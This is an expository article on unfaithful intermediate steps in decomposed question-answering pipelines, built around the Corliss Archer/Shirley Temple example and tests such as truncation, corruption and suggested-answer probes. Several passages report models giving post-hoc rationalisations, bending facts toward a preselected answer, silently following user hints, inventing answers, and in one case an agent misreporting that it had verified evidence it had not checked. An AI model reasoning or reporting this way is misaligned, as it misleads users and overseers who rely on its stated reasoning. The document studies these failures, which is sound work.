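# Unfaithful intermediate steps in question-decomposition pipelines: how to model and detect them

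## What a decomposed pipeline is and how a step in it can be wrong

A decomposed pipeline is a question-answering system, usually built around a language model, that splits a question into sub-questions, answers each one, and combines these sub-answers into a final answer. Developers use such systems mainly for multi-hop questions, which need two or more facts and often require the system to find one fact before it can look up the next. The list of sub-answers printed above the final answer may not explain it, even though it looks like an explanation, because a sub-answer can be false, lack any support in the evidence, or have had no influence on the final answer.

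### The three stages

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) describe one such pipeline in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. In the decomposition stage, the model receives the question and writes a list of sub-questions. Some stand on their own, while others refer to answers the model has not yet produced. In the sub-question stage, the model answers those that stand on their own. It then receives these answers and rewrites the list, dropping some entries and replacing references with sub-answers. The two stages alternate until the model outputs a predefined signal that it has enough information. In the final stage, recomposition, the model receives the original question with all the sub-questions and their answers, and uses them to answer the original question.

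In factored decomposition, each sub-question goes into a fresh context that does not contain the original question. Other pipelines keep everything in one context, and many add a search engine so that sub-answers draw on retrieved documents. In all of them, the recomposing model receives the original question and can draw on what it learned in training. Nothing forces it to use the sub-answers, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues concede that it can still selectively ignore them.

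One reason to build such a system is to answer harder questions. On yes/no questions from HotpotQA, a collection of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia pages, a 2023 model scored 77.0% when it answered directly after a few worked examples and 83.0% with factored decomposition. Ordinary chain of thought, in which a model writes step-by-step reasoning in one pass before its answer, reached 87.3%, so accuracy alone would not have justified the added complexity.

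Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, give newer evidence from Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model. They selected two-hop questions that the model had got wrong even though it could answer both parts. Leading it through the sub-questions raised its average score on these from about 7% to about 40%, a bigger gain than telling it to think step by step produced. A low starting score is expected because the questions were chosen for failure, but scores also rose on the full question set. Meng and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound because the dataset supplied the sub-questions, while a working pipeline has to write its own.

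The other reason to decompose a question is to make the answer easier to inspect. Someone who cannot tell whether a final answer is right may still be able to check two short claims that lead to it, but this only helps if the answer came from those claims.

### A question with two hops

One HotpotQA question appears in several papers: "What government position was held by the woman who portrayed Corliss Archer" in the 1945 film *Kiss and Tell*? *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) prints it with two human-verified sub-questions. The first is which woman portrayed Corliss Archer in the film, and the answer is Shirley Temple. The second is what government position Shirley Temple held, and the answer is Chief of Protocol, the official in charge of American diplomatic ceremony, a post she held in 1976 and 1977.

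Temple is a bridge entity, in the terminology of *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018). The question describes her without naming her, and the second fact can't be found until she is identified. Her Wikipedia page is therefore harder to find than the one for *Kiss and Tell*. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (Kumar, 2026) points out that the question contains that title word for word but not the name Shirley Temple.

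Other women also played Corliss Archer. Janet Waldo voiced her for years on the CBS radio comedy *Meet Corliss Archer*, so a model that answers "Janet Waldo" has the right character but the wrong production. The mistake is easy to make. Lecture slides from UT Austin that draw the question as a chain of documents include a *Meet Corliss Archer* page beside the ones about the film and about Temple. If Waldo is the intermediate answer, the next question is which government position she held, and the pipeline must either report that it found none or make one up.

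The wording of a sub-question can cause a similar error before it is answered. Joan Caulfield played Corliss on Broadway in 1943, in a play also called *Kiss and Tell*. Kumar prints the question without the words "the film", which makes Caulfield a defensible answer. If a decomposition stage drops the same two words, it has produced a bad sub-question, and even a competent answer to it will mislead the later steps.

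### Correct, grounded, faithful

A step is correct if its claim is true, so "Shirley Temple" is correct here and "Janet Waldo" is not. Benchmarks apply a narrower test by comparing answers with a stored string. Temple was also ambassador to Ghana and later to Czechoslovakia, and *Conditional Self-Attention for Query-based Summarization* (2020) reprints passages with this question in which a single sentence lists both ambassadorships and the protocol post. The benchmark would still mark the answer "ambassador to Ghana" wrong, although it is true.

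A step is grounded if the evidence available when the model wrote it supports its claim. A grounded step can still be false, because the evidence can be wrong. For example, *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* lists the right answer to a question about Temple's position, then prints a training example for the same question that gives the position as "Chief of Staff". If a pipeline retrieved that example and answered "Chief of Staff", its sub-answer would be grounded but false.

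The opposite combination, a step that is true but ungrounded, is probably more common. For example, the search might return nothing useful, and the model might write "Shirley Temple" from what it learned in training. An auditor should care about this even when the answer is right, because the same habit produces an invented name, in the same confident format, when the actress is more obscure. Retrieving the right page doesn't guarantee a grounded step either. Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* that when a search agent keeps retrieving, redundant and noisy material accumulates and interferes with its reasoning. An agent could have the page on Temple among that material and still write "Secretary of State", an office she never held.

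Faithfulness concerns the relation between the stated reasoning and the model that produced it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a faithful interpretation of a model's output as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing the interpretation is to people. They worry about explanations that are plausible but not faithful. For example, a judge who reads a convincing account of why a program rates a defendant likely to reoffend, and mistakes it for the program's actual reasoning, may be worse off than a judge with no account.

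Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines apply directly to pipelines. One is that human judgement of an explanation's quality cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could see how the model worked would not need the explanation. The other is that human-provided gold labels cannot measure it either, because they show what the model should have done. Checking whether the steps seem sensible therefore measures plausibility, while comparing them with the dataset's sub-answers measures correctness. They also doubt that any explanation is strictly faithful, and ask for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes or no.

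Suppose the model finds the film's page and writes "Shirley Temple", then finds Temple's page, writes "Chief of Protocol", and gives that as its answer. Both steps are true and supported. But the question has been public since 2018, so the model may well have seen it in training. If it would have given the same answer with the sub-answers blanked out, it didn't use them, and the record misdescribes how it reached the answer. Reading the record can't reveal this, so one has to change the steps and check whether the answer changes.

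In a run that fails, the model writes "Janet Waldo", finds no public office in her biography, and concludes that the woman held none. The step and the conclusion are both wrong, but the model used the step as the record shows. This kind of failure is much better for anyone who has to repair the system, because they can find the error in the record.

A step can also be misleading about its origin. Radhakrishnan and colleagues distinguish ignored reasoning, as in the flawless-looking run, from biased reasoning, which is influenced by something it never mentions. For example, a user might add a guess that the office was Secretary of State, and the model might write a sub-answer to match. The final answer follows from that sub-answer, but the record doesn't show that the sub-answer came from the user's guess.

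The literature uses "unfaithful" loosely for several of these faults. Meng and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B two-hop questions with the two documents needed to answer them, and asked it the sub-questions separately. They counted a case as unfaithful when the model answered the two-hop question correctly but got a sub-question wrong. For English questions over English documents, the model got only the first sub-question wrong in 7% of the two-hop questions it had answered correctly. For Chinese questions in the multilingual settings, the figure was 33%. This inconsistency is striking, but it differs from unfaithfulness as Jacovi and Goldberg define it. The sub-answers came from separate queries and were never offered as the reasoning behind the two-hop answer, so they could not misreport it. Meng and colleagues also measured how much each document contributed to the correct answer, and the bridging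 document accounted for at least a third, so the model was evidently using it.

They also count the reverse case, which they call compositional failure, in which both sub-answers are right but the final answer is wrong. This reaches 18% of the wrongly answered two-hop questions. The two percentages have different bases, so they can't be added or compared.

Kumar lists the tool RAGAS among "faithfulness metrics", but it scores whether the retrieved context supports an answer, which is groundedness. Jacovi and Goldberg complained in 2020 that the field had not standardised its terms, and it still hasn't. Readers therefore have to check the method section to find out what a faithfulness score compares.

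### Datasets and detection metrics

Most experiments on such pipelines use a few question datasets. HotpotQA, which Yang and colleagues built with crowd workers, has 112,779 questions, each with the sentences needed to answer it marked as supporting facts. The larger 2WikiMultihopQA has 167,454 training questions of two to four hops, according to *Locate Then Ask* (2022), and includes annotated evidence for the reasoning path. MuSiQue, also of two to four hops, provides a reference decomposition for its questions, and Kumar notes that it was built to resist shortcuts that let a system skip a hop. Yang and colleagues estimated from a sample that about 6% of HotpotQA's harder questions allow such a shortcut because they need only one of their two paragraphs.

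Researchers score a detector of bad steps by its precision, recall and F1. For example, a detector might flag 25 of 100 sub-answers and catch 15 of the 20 that are false. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 15/25 or 0.60. Recall is the share of false sub-answers that the detector caught, 15/20 or 0.75. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), here 0.67, and drops sharply if either is low. Accuracy is a poor guide because a detector that flags nothing would still be right about 80 of the 100.

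Confusingly, question-answering papers also compute F1 over the words of an answer, where precision is the share of predicted words that occur in the reference and recall is the share of reference words that occur in the prediction. By that measure, "Chief of Staff" scores 0.67 against "Chief of Protocol", because two of the three words match. Yang and colleagues added a stricter joint score that covers both the answer and its supporting facts. Their 2018 baseline, choosing among ten paragraphs, matched the reference answer exactly on 45% of test questions, but matched both the answer and the full set of supporting sentences on only 12%. Some of that gap reflects the annotation, since crowd workers agreed less about supporting facts than about answers, but answer scores alone still miss many errors in the supporting facts.

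AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen false step gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one. If two false steps score 0.9 and 0.4, and three true ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the false step scores higher in five of the six false-true pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. Unlike precision and recall, AUC doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging a step. Kumar prefers it for this reason, because no threshold will make a detector useful if it can't rank false steps above true ones.

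A good AUC does not guarantee useful flags. The detector in the count above wrongly flagged 10 of 80 true steps, or one in eight. If it performed exactly as well on true and false steps in a set of 1,000 sub-answers, of which only 20 were false, it would still catch 15 false steps but would also flag about 122 true ones. Its precision would fall from 0.60 to about 0.11, even though its AUC would be unchanged.

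## How false sub-answers get in and spread

A false sub-answer can come from the sub-question, the search results, the model's reading of those results, or a conclusion the model has already reached. Repairing a pipeline requires knowing which, because a better search engine won't help if the sub-question asks about the wrong person.

### Faulty sub-questions

A question presupposes a claim if it only makes sense when the claim is true. "What government position did the actress hold?" presupposes that she held one, which is true if the actress is Shirley Temple. But if the decomposition stage produces "To which government position did voters elect the actress?", the presupposition is false. Presidents appoint the Chief of Protocol, the post Temple held, so the wording makes the answering model more likely to name an office she never held. A presupposition can also become false midway through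 a run. If an earlier step misidentifies the actress as Janet Waldo, the radio actress, even the first question has a false presupposition, because Waldo held no government position.

Models should reject a question with a false premise, but they often answer it. *MultiHoax* (2025), a dataset of multi-hop questions with false premises, grew out of the observation that models miss implicit falsehoods and give misleading answers. According to the paper, earlier multi-hop benchmarks did not test whether a model rejects a false premise inside a chain of reasoning.

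In *If We May De-Presuppose*, Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025) try to remove presuppositions from questions before a model reasons about them. Their task is claim verification, which means deciding whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. A language model first turns the claim into questions, then rewrites each one as simpler questions that take nothing for granted. A reasoning model then judges the claim, given the evidence and all the questions.

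Their example is the claim that a Bollywood movie won an Oscar in 1928. Ordinary decomposition produces the question of which Bollywood movie won, although the first Oscars ceremony took place in 1929. The rewritten questions are, in order, whether there was an Oscar in 1928, whether any Bollywood movie won it, and which one did. The same rewriting would turn the Waldo question into "Did Janet Waldo hold a government position?" and "If so, which?", and a "no" to the first would end the chain.

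Roy Dipta and Ferraro report improvements of 2–5% over strong baselines, but most of the gain comes from asking questions at all, rather than from removing their presuppositions. They measure balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on supported and unsupported claims. With one of their three prompts and the open-weight reasoning model QwQ-32B, balanced accuracy on biomedical claims rose from 72.3% without questions to 76.7% with ordinary questions and 77.7% with presupposition-free ones. On claims from Wikipedia, the corresponding scores were 73.4%, 78.2% and 76.4%, so removing the presuppositions lowered accuracy by almost two points. OpenAI's o4-mini gained 1.3 to 3.5 points from the rewriting on a subset of 300 biomedical claims, but less than a point, or nothing, on the Wikipedia claims. These results contradict Roy Dipta and Ferraro's statement that the method "consistently improves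 performance across all settings". They also did not check by hand that the rewritten questions were free of presuppositions.

In a side experiment more relevant to decomposed pipelines, they added a stage that wrote an explicit answer to each question before the final judgement. Accuracy fell in five of six comparisons, by up to 3.2 points. They suspect that the intermediate answers introduced errors.

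A pipeline could instead fact-check each presupposition, but the checker can be wrong. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that methods which catch more false presuppositions also reject more true ones. On synthetic questions built from Wikidata, Gemini 3 Flash with web search recognised 93.7% of the false presuppositions but accepted only 76.3% of the true ones, and no other set-up accepted more of the true ones. On questions about cancer, every model accepted fewer than half of the true presuppositions.

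False presuppositions are also fairly rare. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 real user questions and found false presuppositions in about 13 of them. At that rate, Gemini's checker would reject about 12 false presuppositions and 21 true ones per hundred questions, so almost two-thirds of its objections would be mistaken. In their comparison, answering directly without checking gave the best expected score. Checking may be more useful inside a pipeline, since a sub-question written after an earlier mistake is more likely to presuppose something false.

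Other sub-questions presuppose nothing false but make no sense on their own. "What government position did she hold?" is clear to anyone who has just read about Temple. In factored decomposition, though, the answering model receives only that sentence, and if it guesses who "she" is, the guess looks like any other sub-answer. Removing presuppositions can make this worse, because it turns one question into a series in which each depends on the one before. One list from Roy Dipta and Ferraro's system includes "If yes, what is reflected in them?" directly after a question about something else. Their reasoning model could probably interpret this question, since it received the claim, the evidence and the whole list together. They also report that the questions covered about 89% of the parts of a claim, but the model that judged coverage could use the evidence to resolve such references, which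 a pipeline with isolated contexts could not do.

A sub-question can also be clear but ask about the wrong thing. For example, if it drops the words "the film" from the original question, the Broadway actress Joan Caulfield becomes a defensible answer. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes a search agent that split a question wrongly and searched for the broadcaster NBC when it needed CBS. The agent repeated the same futile search four times, then invented an answer.

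### Missing and misread evidence

When a search for the cast of *Kiss and Tell* returns nothing useful, the pipeline may fill the gap with a name from the model's training data or a made-up one, instead of reporting the gap or searching again.

*SearchAtlas* (2026) reconstructs which earlier findings each search query depended on, for five search agents on three benchmarks. Failures that recurred across agents included unsupported shortcuts through prior knowledge and conditions in the question that never reached the answer. If an agent drops the detail that the question concerns a 1945 film, for example, it has no basis for choosing Temple over Waldo. A language model made the individual attributions, so some may be wrong.

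Sometimes the search does return a document, but the model cites it for a claim it does not support. The page on the radio comedy *Meet Corliss Archer* names both Waldo and Corliss, but it supports only the radio role. A model might still cite it as evidence that Waldo played Corliss in *Kiss and Tell*. This error is harder to notice than an invented answer with no source, because the source is real and contains the right names.

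An agent can also exaggerate its evidence for a correct answer. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) includes a run in which an agent found the correct title of an essay, then claimed to have independently verified seven talks and every condition in the question. Many of the model configurations asked to find this run's errors reported none, apparently because the final answer was correct.

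### How often each fault occurs in Search-R1

Jeon, Yoo and Lee (2026) counted such faults in Search-R1, a 2025 system that uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to alternate between reasoning and searching. For their paper, *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails*, human annotators working with provisional labels from a language model put each run in one category, covering 500 runs on each of three datasets. The counts don't come from GraphRail, the verifier the paper introduces. The table gives percentages of all runs and, separately, of the runs with a correct final answer.

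| Category | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, correct | 2WikiMultihopQA, all | 2WikiMultihopQA, correct | MuSiQue, all | MuSiQue, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 45.2 | 80.4 | 17.4 | 44.9 | 6.2 | 56.3 |
| Claim wrongly attributed to a document | 14.8 | 4.3 | 38.4 | 29.9 | 33.8 | 9.1 |
| Claim made with no evidence | 13.0 | 11.3 | 14.8 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 31.0 |
| Poor reasoning despite the right document | 6.8 | 2.5 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 9.4 | 0.0 |
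| Repeated failed searches | 3.0 | 0.4 | 12.6 | 0.0 | 10.6 | 0.0 |
| Wrong decomposition | 5.0 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.6 |
| Degenerate output | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Other, mainly near misses | 9.2 | – | 5.6 | – | 6.6 | – |

Search-R1 correctly answered 56.2% of the questions from HotpotQA, 38.8% from 2WikiMultihopQA and 11.2% from MuSiQue. On 2WikiMultihopQA, more than half of the correct answers came from runs that contained an error. The share was lower on MuSiQue, but it is based on only 56 correct answers.

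Converting the percentages to counts shows that some faults did much less damage than others. On HotpotQA, about 32 of the 65 runs that made a claim with no evidence still reached the correct answer, compared with only about 12 of the 74 runs with a misattribution. On 2WikiMultihopQA, about 42 of the 74 runs with an unsupported claim reached the correct answer. Unsupported claims probably did less harm on these two datasets because the questions come from Wikipedia, which models have read in training, so such a claim is often a correct memory. On MuSiQue, which was designed to resist shortcuts, only about 17 of 108 such runs reached the correct answer. A company that runs a pipeline over its own private documents should expect an even smaller share to do so.

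Wrong attribution to a document was the most common fault on all three datasets, while wrong decomposition never exceeded 10%, so improving the sub-questions would fix only a small part of this system's problem. This may not be true of other systems. Jeon and colleagues used BM25, which ranks pages by the words they share with the query and would have trouble finding Temple's page from a question that does not name her. A better search engine would probably give the model fewer irrelevant documents to misread. Putting each run in a single category also hides any second fault.

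### Facts bent towards a chosen answer

Checking claims against documents can show that a claim lacks support, but not why the model generated it. The model may have selected "Secretary of State" as its final answer before it generated any sub-answers, and then generated the claim that Temple held that office to support that answer.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether this can happen in five small open-weight models. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict a model's final yes-or-no answer from its internal activations just before the chain of thought began. On three of the four tasks, the probes' AUC was above 0.9 in nearly every case. On logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning helped most, it was between 0.69 and 0.88, which suggests that the models worked out more of the answer while writing.

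They then pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the model wrote its reasoning. This often flipped the answer, and more often than equally large pushes in random directions did. Some models supported the new answer with false claims, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player". Others stated true facts but drew a conclusion that did not follow. The experiment shows that a leaning towards an answer can alter the facts a model states, but not how often this happens without this intervention.

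Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary use, without biasing hints in the prompt. They asked comparison questions in both orders, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", so that one correct answer was yes and the other no. For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model compared the hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 responses. When they reversed the question, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200, often arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

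The latest version of the study has 4,834 pairs of questions about matters such as film release dates, book lengths and locations, mostly involving obscure people, works and places. Each of 15 models, plus a pretrained baseline, answered each question ten times. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
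- Across all questions of that type, its answers leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points from an even split.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that leaning.

These conditions exclude most random mistakes. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49%, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42%. DeepSeek R1 had a rate of 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget had 0.04%, or two pairs. An earlier version of the study reported rates of 3.2% to 19.6%, which fell when the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions. Newer models have replaced all of those tested, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems.

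For the median model, only the facts changed in about half of the unfaithful pairs. A model might give one release date for a film in the first question and another in the second, so that the same answer fitted both. The different wording may simply have led the model to recall different facts, and Arcuschin and colleagues concede that they have not established whether the facts produced the answer or were changed to fit it. That explanation is less plausible for another 18% of pairs, in which the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed.

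More thinking did not always help. Raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking budget from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens increased its rate from 0.04% to 0.25%. With the small budget, the model failed to give a clear yes or no at least once on 27.1% of the questions, often for lack of information. With the large budget this fell to 6.5%, but in some of the cases where it now gave a clear answer, it had invented grounds for that answer. Explicitly allowing "N/A" as an answer lowered the rate for four of five models, though GPT-4o-mini's fell only to 12.81%.

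### How errors compound

A false sub-answer usually becomes the input to the next sub-question. *THOR* (2026) illustrates this with the question of which university the author of *The Hobbit* attended. If the pipeline misidentifies the author as Peter Jackson, who directed the films, it then looks up Jackson's education. Each later step is consistent with the one before, but the final answer is about Jackson rather than J.R.R. Tolkien.

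The simplest model assumes that each step fails independently with the same probability. If four steps are each right 95% of the time, the chance that all four are right is 0.95^4, or about 81%. With an error rate of ε per step, the chance that all N steps are right is (1 − ε)^N. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula to find how many steps a model can take before its success rate falls below a chosen level. The chance of a run without errors drops below one half at the 14th step if accuracy per step is 95%, and at the 69th if it is 99%.

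*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states that using this formula for the final answer assumes that the steps fail independently and that the final answer is correct if and only if every step is. Both assumptions fail for decomposed pipelines. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) traces the popular version of the argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who applied it in 2023 to every token a language model writes. The paper objects that the argument only loosely fits models that can look back at their own output.

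Models tend to make more errors after earlier errors. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark of medical conversations, reports that GPT-5 was wrong 38.6% of the time after a wrong response but only 6.3% of the time after a correct one. Some of that gap may exist because certain conversations are harder throughout. Sinha and colleagues ruled out this explanation in a much simpler task, in which a model looked up numbers in a supplied list and kept a running total. They rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of errors, then checked whether the model's next addition was correct, regardless of whether the total it started from was right. The more errors the record contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. The effect persisted in larger models but was largely absent in models that reason at length before responding.

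The effect appears to be smaller in multi-hop questions. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on four-step questions. Models got the fourth step wrong 33.0% of the time when they built on their own earlier answers, and 28.3% of the time when the researchers supplied the correct ones. Most of the errors at that step therefore came from the difficulty of the step itself.

The 81% figure can still hold despite this kind of dependence. The chance that all four steps are right equals the chance that the first is right, times the chance that the second is right given a correct first, and so on. If 95% is each step's accuracy when everything before it is correct, the product is exact. Using the average accuracy over all steps instead is a mistake. Suppose a step is right 95% of the time after a correct step but only 60% of the time after a wrong one. Average accuracy over four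 steps is then 93.3%, which gives 76% when raised to the fourth power, although 81% of runs are free of errors. Developers using the formula should therefore measure each step's accuracy on correct inputs.

The other assumption, that the final answer is correct only if every step is, causes more trouble. Two errors can cancel out. A pipeline might name Waldo as the actress and then state that Waldo was Chief of Protocol, in which case both sub-answers are false but the final answer is right. An error can also go unused, as when the recomposing model ignores the sub-answer "Janet Waldo" and answers from what it learned about Temple in training. Of Search-R1's runs on 2WikiMultihopQA, 17.4% were free of errors but 38.8% ended in a correct answer.

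The assumption also fails in the other direction. Gu and colleagues found that even when models answered all four separate sub-questions correctly, the models got only about 60% of the full questions right without a chain of thought. Writing one out added 21.9 points. The models knew the facts but often failed to combine them, which is consistent with the compositional failures in Gemma 3 27B.

Planting an error on purpose shows more directly whether it does damage. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) corrupted a search agent's evidence or query at a chosen step and let the agent continue. A fault at the first step can misdirect the next query and surface only later, as a wrong answer. They count recovered runs separately from failed ones because the agent can also find better evidence at a later step and still answer correctly.

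Whether an agent recovers depends partly on what other evidence it has. *MemDoctor* (2026) reports tests of an agent that stores what it learns in memory. A distorted record raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when nothing else supported the right answer, but by only 10 when other records or images did. For the Corliss Archer question, a pipeline could still detect that Waldo is wrong if it has retrieved both the film's page and Temple's biography, but not if it has only the page on the radio comedy.

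## Deciding how much each step may see

A model can copy a user's guess into a sub-answer only if the guess is in its context, the text it receives for that call. Developers can therefore prevent some false sub-answers by hiding information from steps that don't need it. But hiding information can also cause new errors, because a sub-question may be unclear without it.

### Three designs

Ordinary chain of thought keeps the question, the reasoning and the answer in one context. Chain-of-thought decomposition, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues call it, keeps that single context and only adds a format in which the model writes a sub-question, answers it at once, and continues until it has enough information. Factored decomposition also changes what the model sees when it answers a sub-question.

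Suppose the user who asks the Corliss Archer question adds the guess that the office was Secretary of State. In the first two designs, the model has this guess in view when it writes down Shirley Temple's office. In factored decomposition, it sees only a short question about Temple. For this question, the procedure runs as follows:

1. **Initial list.** The model reads the full question and writes numbered sub-questions. Its instructions say that someone else will answer them without seeing the original, so each must contain everything needed to answer it. The first might be "Which woman portrayed Corliss Archer in the 1945 film *Kiss and Tell*?"
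2. **References.** The second sub-question depends on the first, so the model puts a numbered placeholder where the name belongs: "What government position did [answer 1] hold?"
3. **Isolated answering.** The pipeline sends each sub-question that has no placeholder to the model in a fresh context. The model may reply "Unknown" if it can't make a reasonable guess. Here it replies "Shirley Temple".
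4. **List update.** The pipeline returns the sub-answer to the context that holds the list, and the model fills in the placeholder: "What government position did Shirley Temple hold?" Step 3 then repeats with this question.
5. **Recomposition.** In a new prompt, the model receives the original question with both sub-answers and replies "Chief of Protocol".

The user's guess is missing only from step 3. The model still sees it while writing the list of sub-questions and choosing the final answer. If the model writes the sub-question "When was Shirley Temple Secretary of State?", the guess also enters the isolated context.

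### The 2023 comparison

Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared the three designs on one model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3 and fine-tuned to be helpful. They used 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets: HotpotQA (yes/no questions only), StrategyQA (questions with implicit reasoning steps), OpenBookQA (elementary science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). Each design's prompt included worked examples based on the same 14 questions.

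| Average over four datasets | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Truncation score (higher = more reliance on the steps) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed after corruption (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy lost to a wrong hint (points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

The 0.4-point gap in accuracy between the first two designs is about five questions in 1,200, so it means little. Factored decomposition was clearly less accurate than either, though still better than the 79.7% the model scored when it answered directly after worked examples. It did worst relative to the alternatives on OpenBookQA, where it scored 85.7%, against 91.0% for chain of thought and 88.0% for direct answers. Few elementary science questions need several separate facts, so splitting them up helps little.

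The other three rows are tests of faithfulness. The first two come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), and the third comes from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023).

In a truncation test, the tester cuts the reasoning off after each step in turn, starting with no steps, and asks for the final answer each time. If the model gives the same answer with no steps as with all of them, it probably didn't need them. Radhakrishnan and colleagues plotted the percentage of answers that matched the answer given with full reasoning against the percentage of the reasoning supplied. The score is the area between this curve and a horizontal line at 100%, so a model that never changed its answer would score zero.

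In a **corruption** test, the tester replaces one step with a false version, lets the model rewrite everything after it, and checks whether the final answer changes. In the Corliss Archer example, the tester would replace "Shirley Temple" with "Janet Waldo" and let the pipeline look up Waldo's government career. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did this at three random places in each piece of reasoning. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) still uses the test, combined with analysis of the model's internal states, but includes only runs with a correct final answer. This separates bad reasoning from plain failure at the task, but it excludes the runs with wrong answers, which an auditor most needs to understand.

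In the suggested-answer test, the user names a wrong option as the probable answer and asks for the model's view. The tester measures how much accuracy falls and checks whether the reasoning mentions the suggestion. Reasoning that follows the suggestion without mentioning it counts as biased.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also tested a subtler bias from Turpin and colleagues, in which the correct option in every worked example was "A". It had little effect on any of the three designs. Chain of thought lost 1.2 points and one-context decomposition lost 2.8, while factored decomposition gained 2.1, which they attribute to noise. Isolation therefore showed a clear advantage in only one of the two bias tests.

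### Why the tests disagree

Factored decomposition does best on all three tests, but the order of the other two designs depends on the test. Decomposition in one context does far better than chain of thought on the corruption test. On the suggested-answer test it does worse than chain of thought, and worse even than direct answering, which lost 16.6 points. Radhakrishnan and colleagues rescale the scores and average them, which ranks decomposition in one context above chain of thought overall. They acknowledge that they have no argument for which test matters more, and a different weighting could reverse the order.

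The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. Corrupting the sub-answers tests whether the final answer follows them, while the hint tests whether something unmentioned influences the answer, possibly through the sub-answers. A model that decomposes a question in one context can copy the hint into a sub-answer and then follow that sub-answer faithfully, so it scores well on the first test and badly on the second. Writing the reasoning as questions and answers seems to make the model use its steps more, but it doesn't prevent the hint from influencing those steps.

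An unchanged answer after corruption is also ambiguous, because the model may have noticed the error and corrected it rather than ignored its reasoning. In one published sample, the tester changed a step about the full moon to claim that seeing one turns people into werewolves. The model then wrote that nothing special happens and kept its correct answer. On inspection, Radhakrishnan and colleagues judged that only a little over two-thirds of the corrupted samples contained errors that should almost certainly have changed the answer.

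Results also depend heavily on the questions. Lanham and colleagues ran the tests on eight multiple-choice tasks with a 175-billion-parameter model. Truncating the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on easy science questions. The model scored 96% on the easy questions with or without a chain of thought, so the chain was hardly needed there. On AQuA, the chain raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. Similarly, a pipeline's answer may depend on its steps when the question is about an obscure actress but not when it is about Shirley Temple. Developers should therefore run these tests on questions like those their users ask.

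In a small study from a 2023 hackathon, *Preliminary measures of faithfulness in least-to-most prompting*, Bagiński, Nowak and colleagues applied a similar test to least-to-most prompting, in which a model solves sub-problems in order and sees all its earlier answers. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for the final answer after it had solved zero to five sub-problems. On AQuA, accuracy was 18% with no sub-problems solved, and 25, 21, 26, 34 and 28% with one to five solved. On a task of joining the last letters of seven words, it was 36% with none solved, and 62, 66, 71, 38 and 84% with one to five.

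The drop to 38% came from the model's reliance on the routine. Each sub-problem had added one word to the list, but the final question was asked one sub-problem early and so added two. In the published example, the model handled only the first. The study concludes that the model did not reason post hoc, that is, did not settle on its answer before writing the steps. This conclusion is too strong for such uneven results, though the letter task does suggest that the sub-answers influenced the final answer.

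### What isolation achieves and what it costs

Radhakrishnan and colleagues attribute the advantage of factored decomposition partly to the separate contexts, but their prompts also differed. In the recomposition prompt, they state that the sub-answers are correct and tell the model to "defer to them on all matters". In the prompts for the other two designs, they only ask for the most likely answer given the reasoning. An instruction to defer would make the model follow a corrupted sub-answer more often and a user's hint less often, and they observed both. They did not test one-context decomposition with the same instruction, so the separate effect of isolation remains unknown. This is mildly good news for someone building a pipeline, since adding the instruction takes much less compute than running every sub-question separately.

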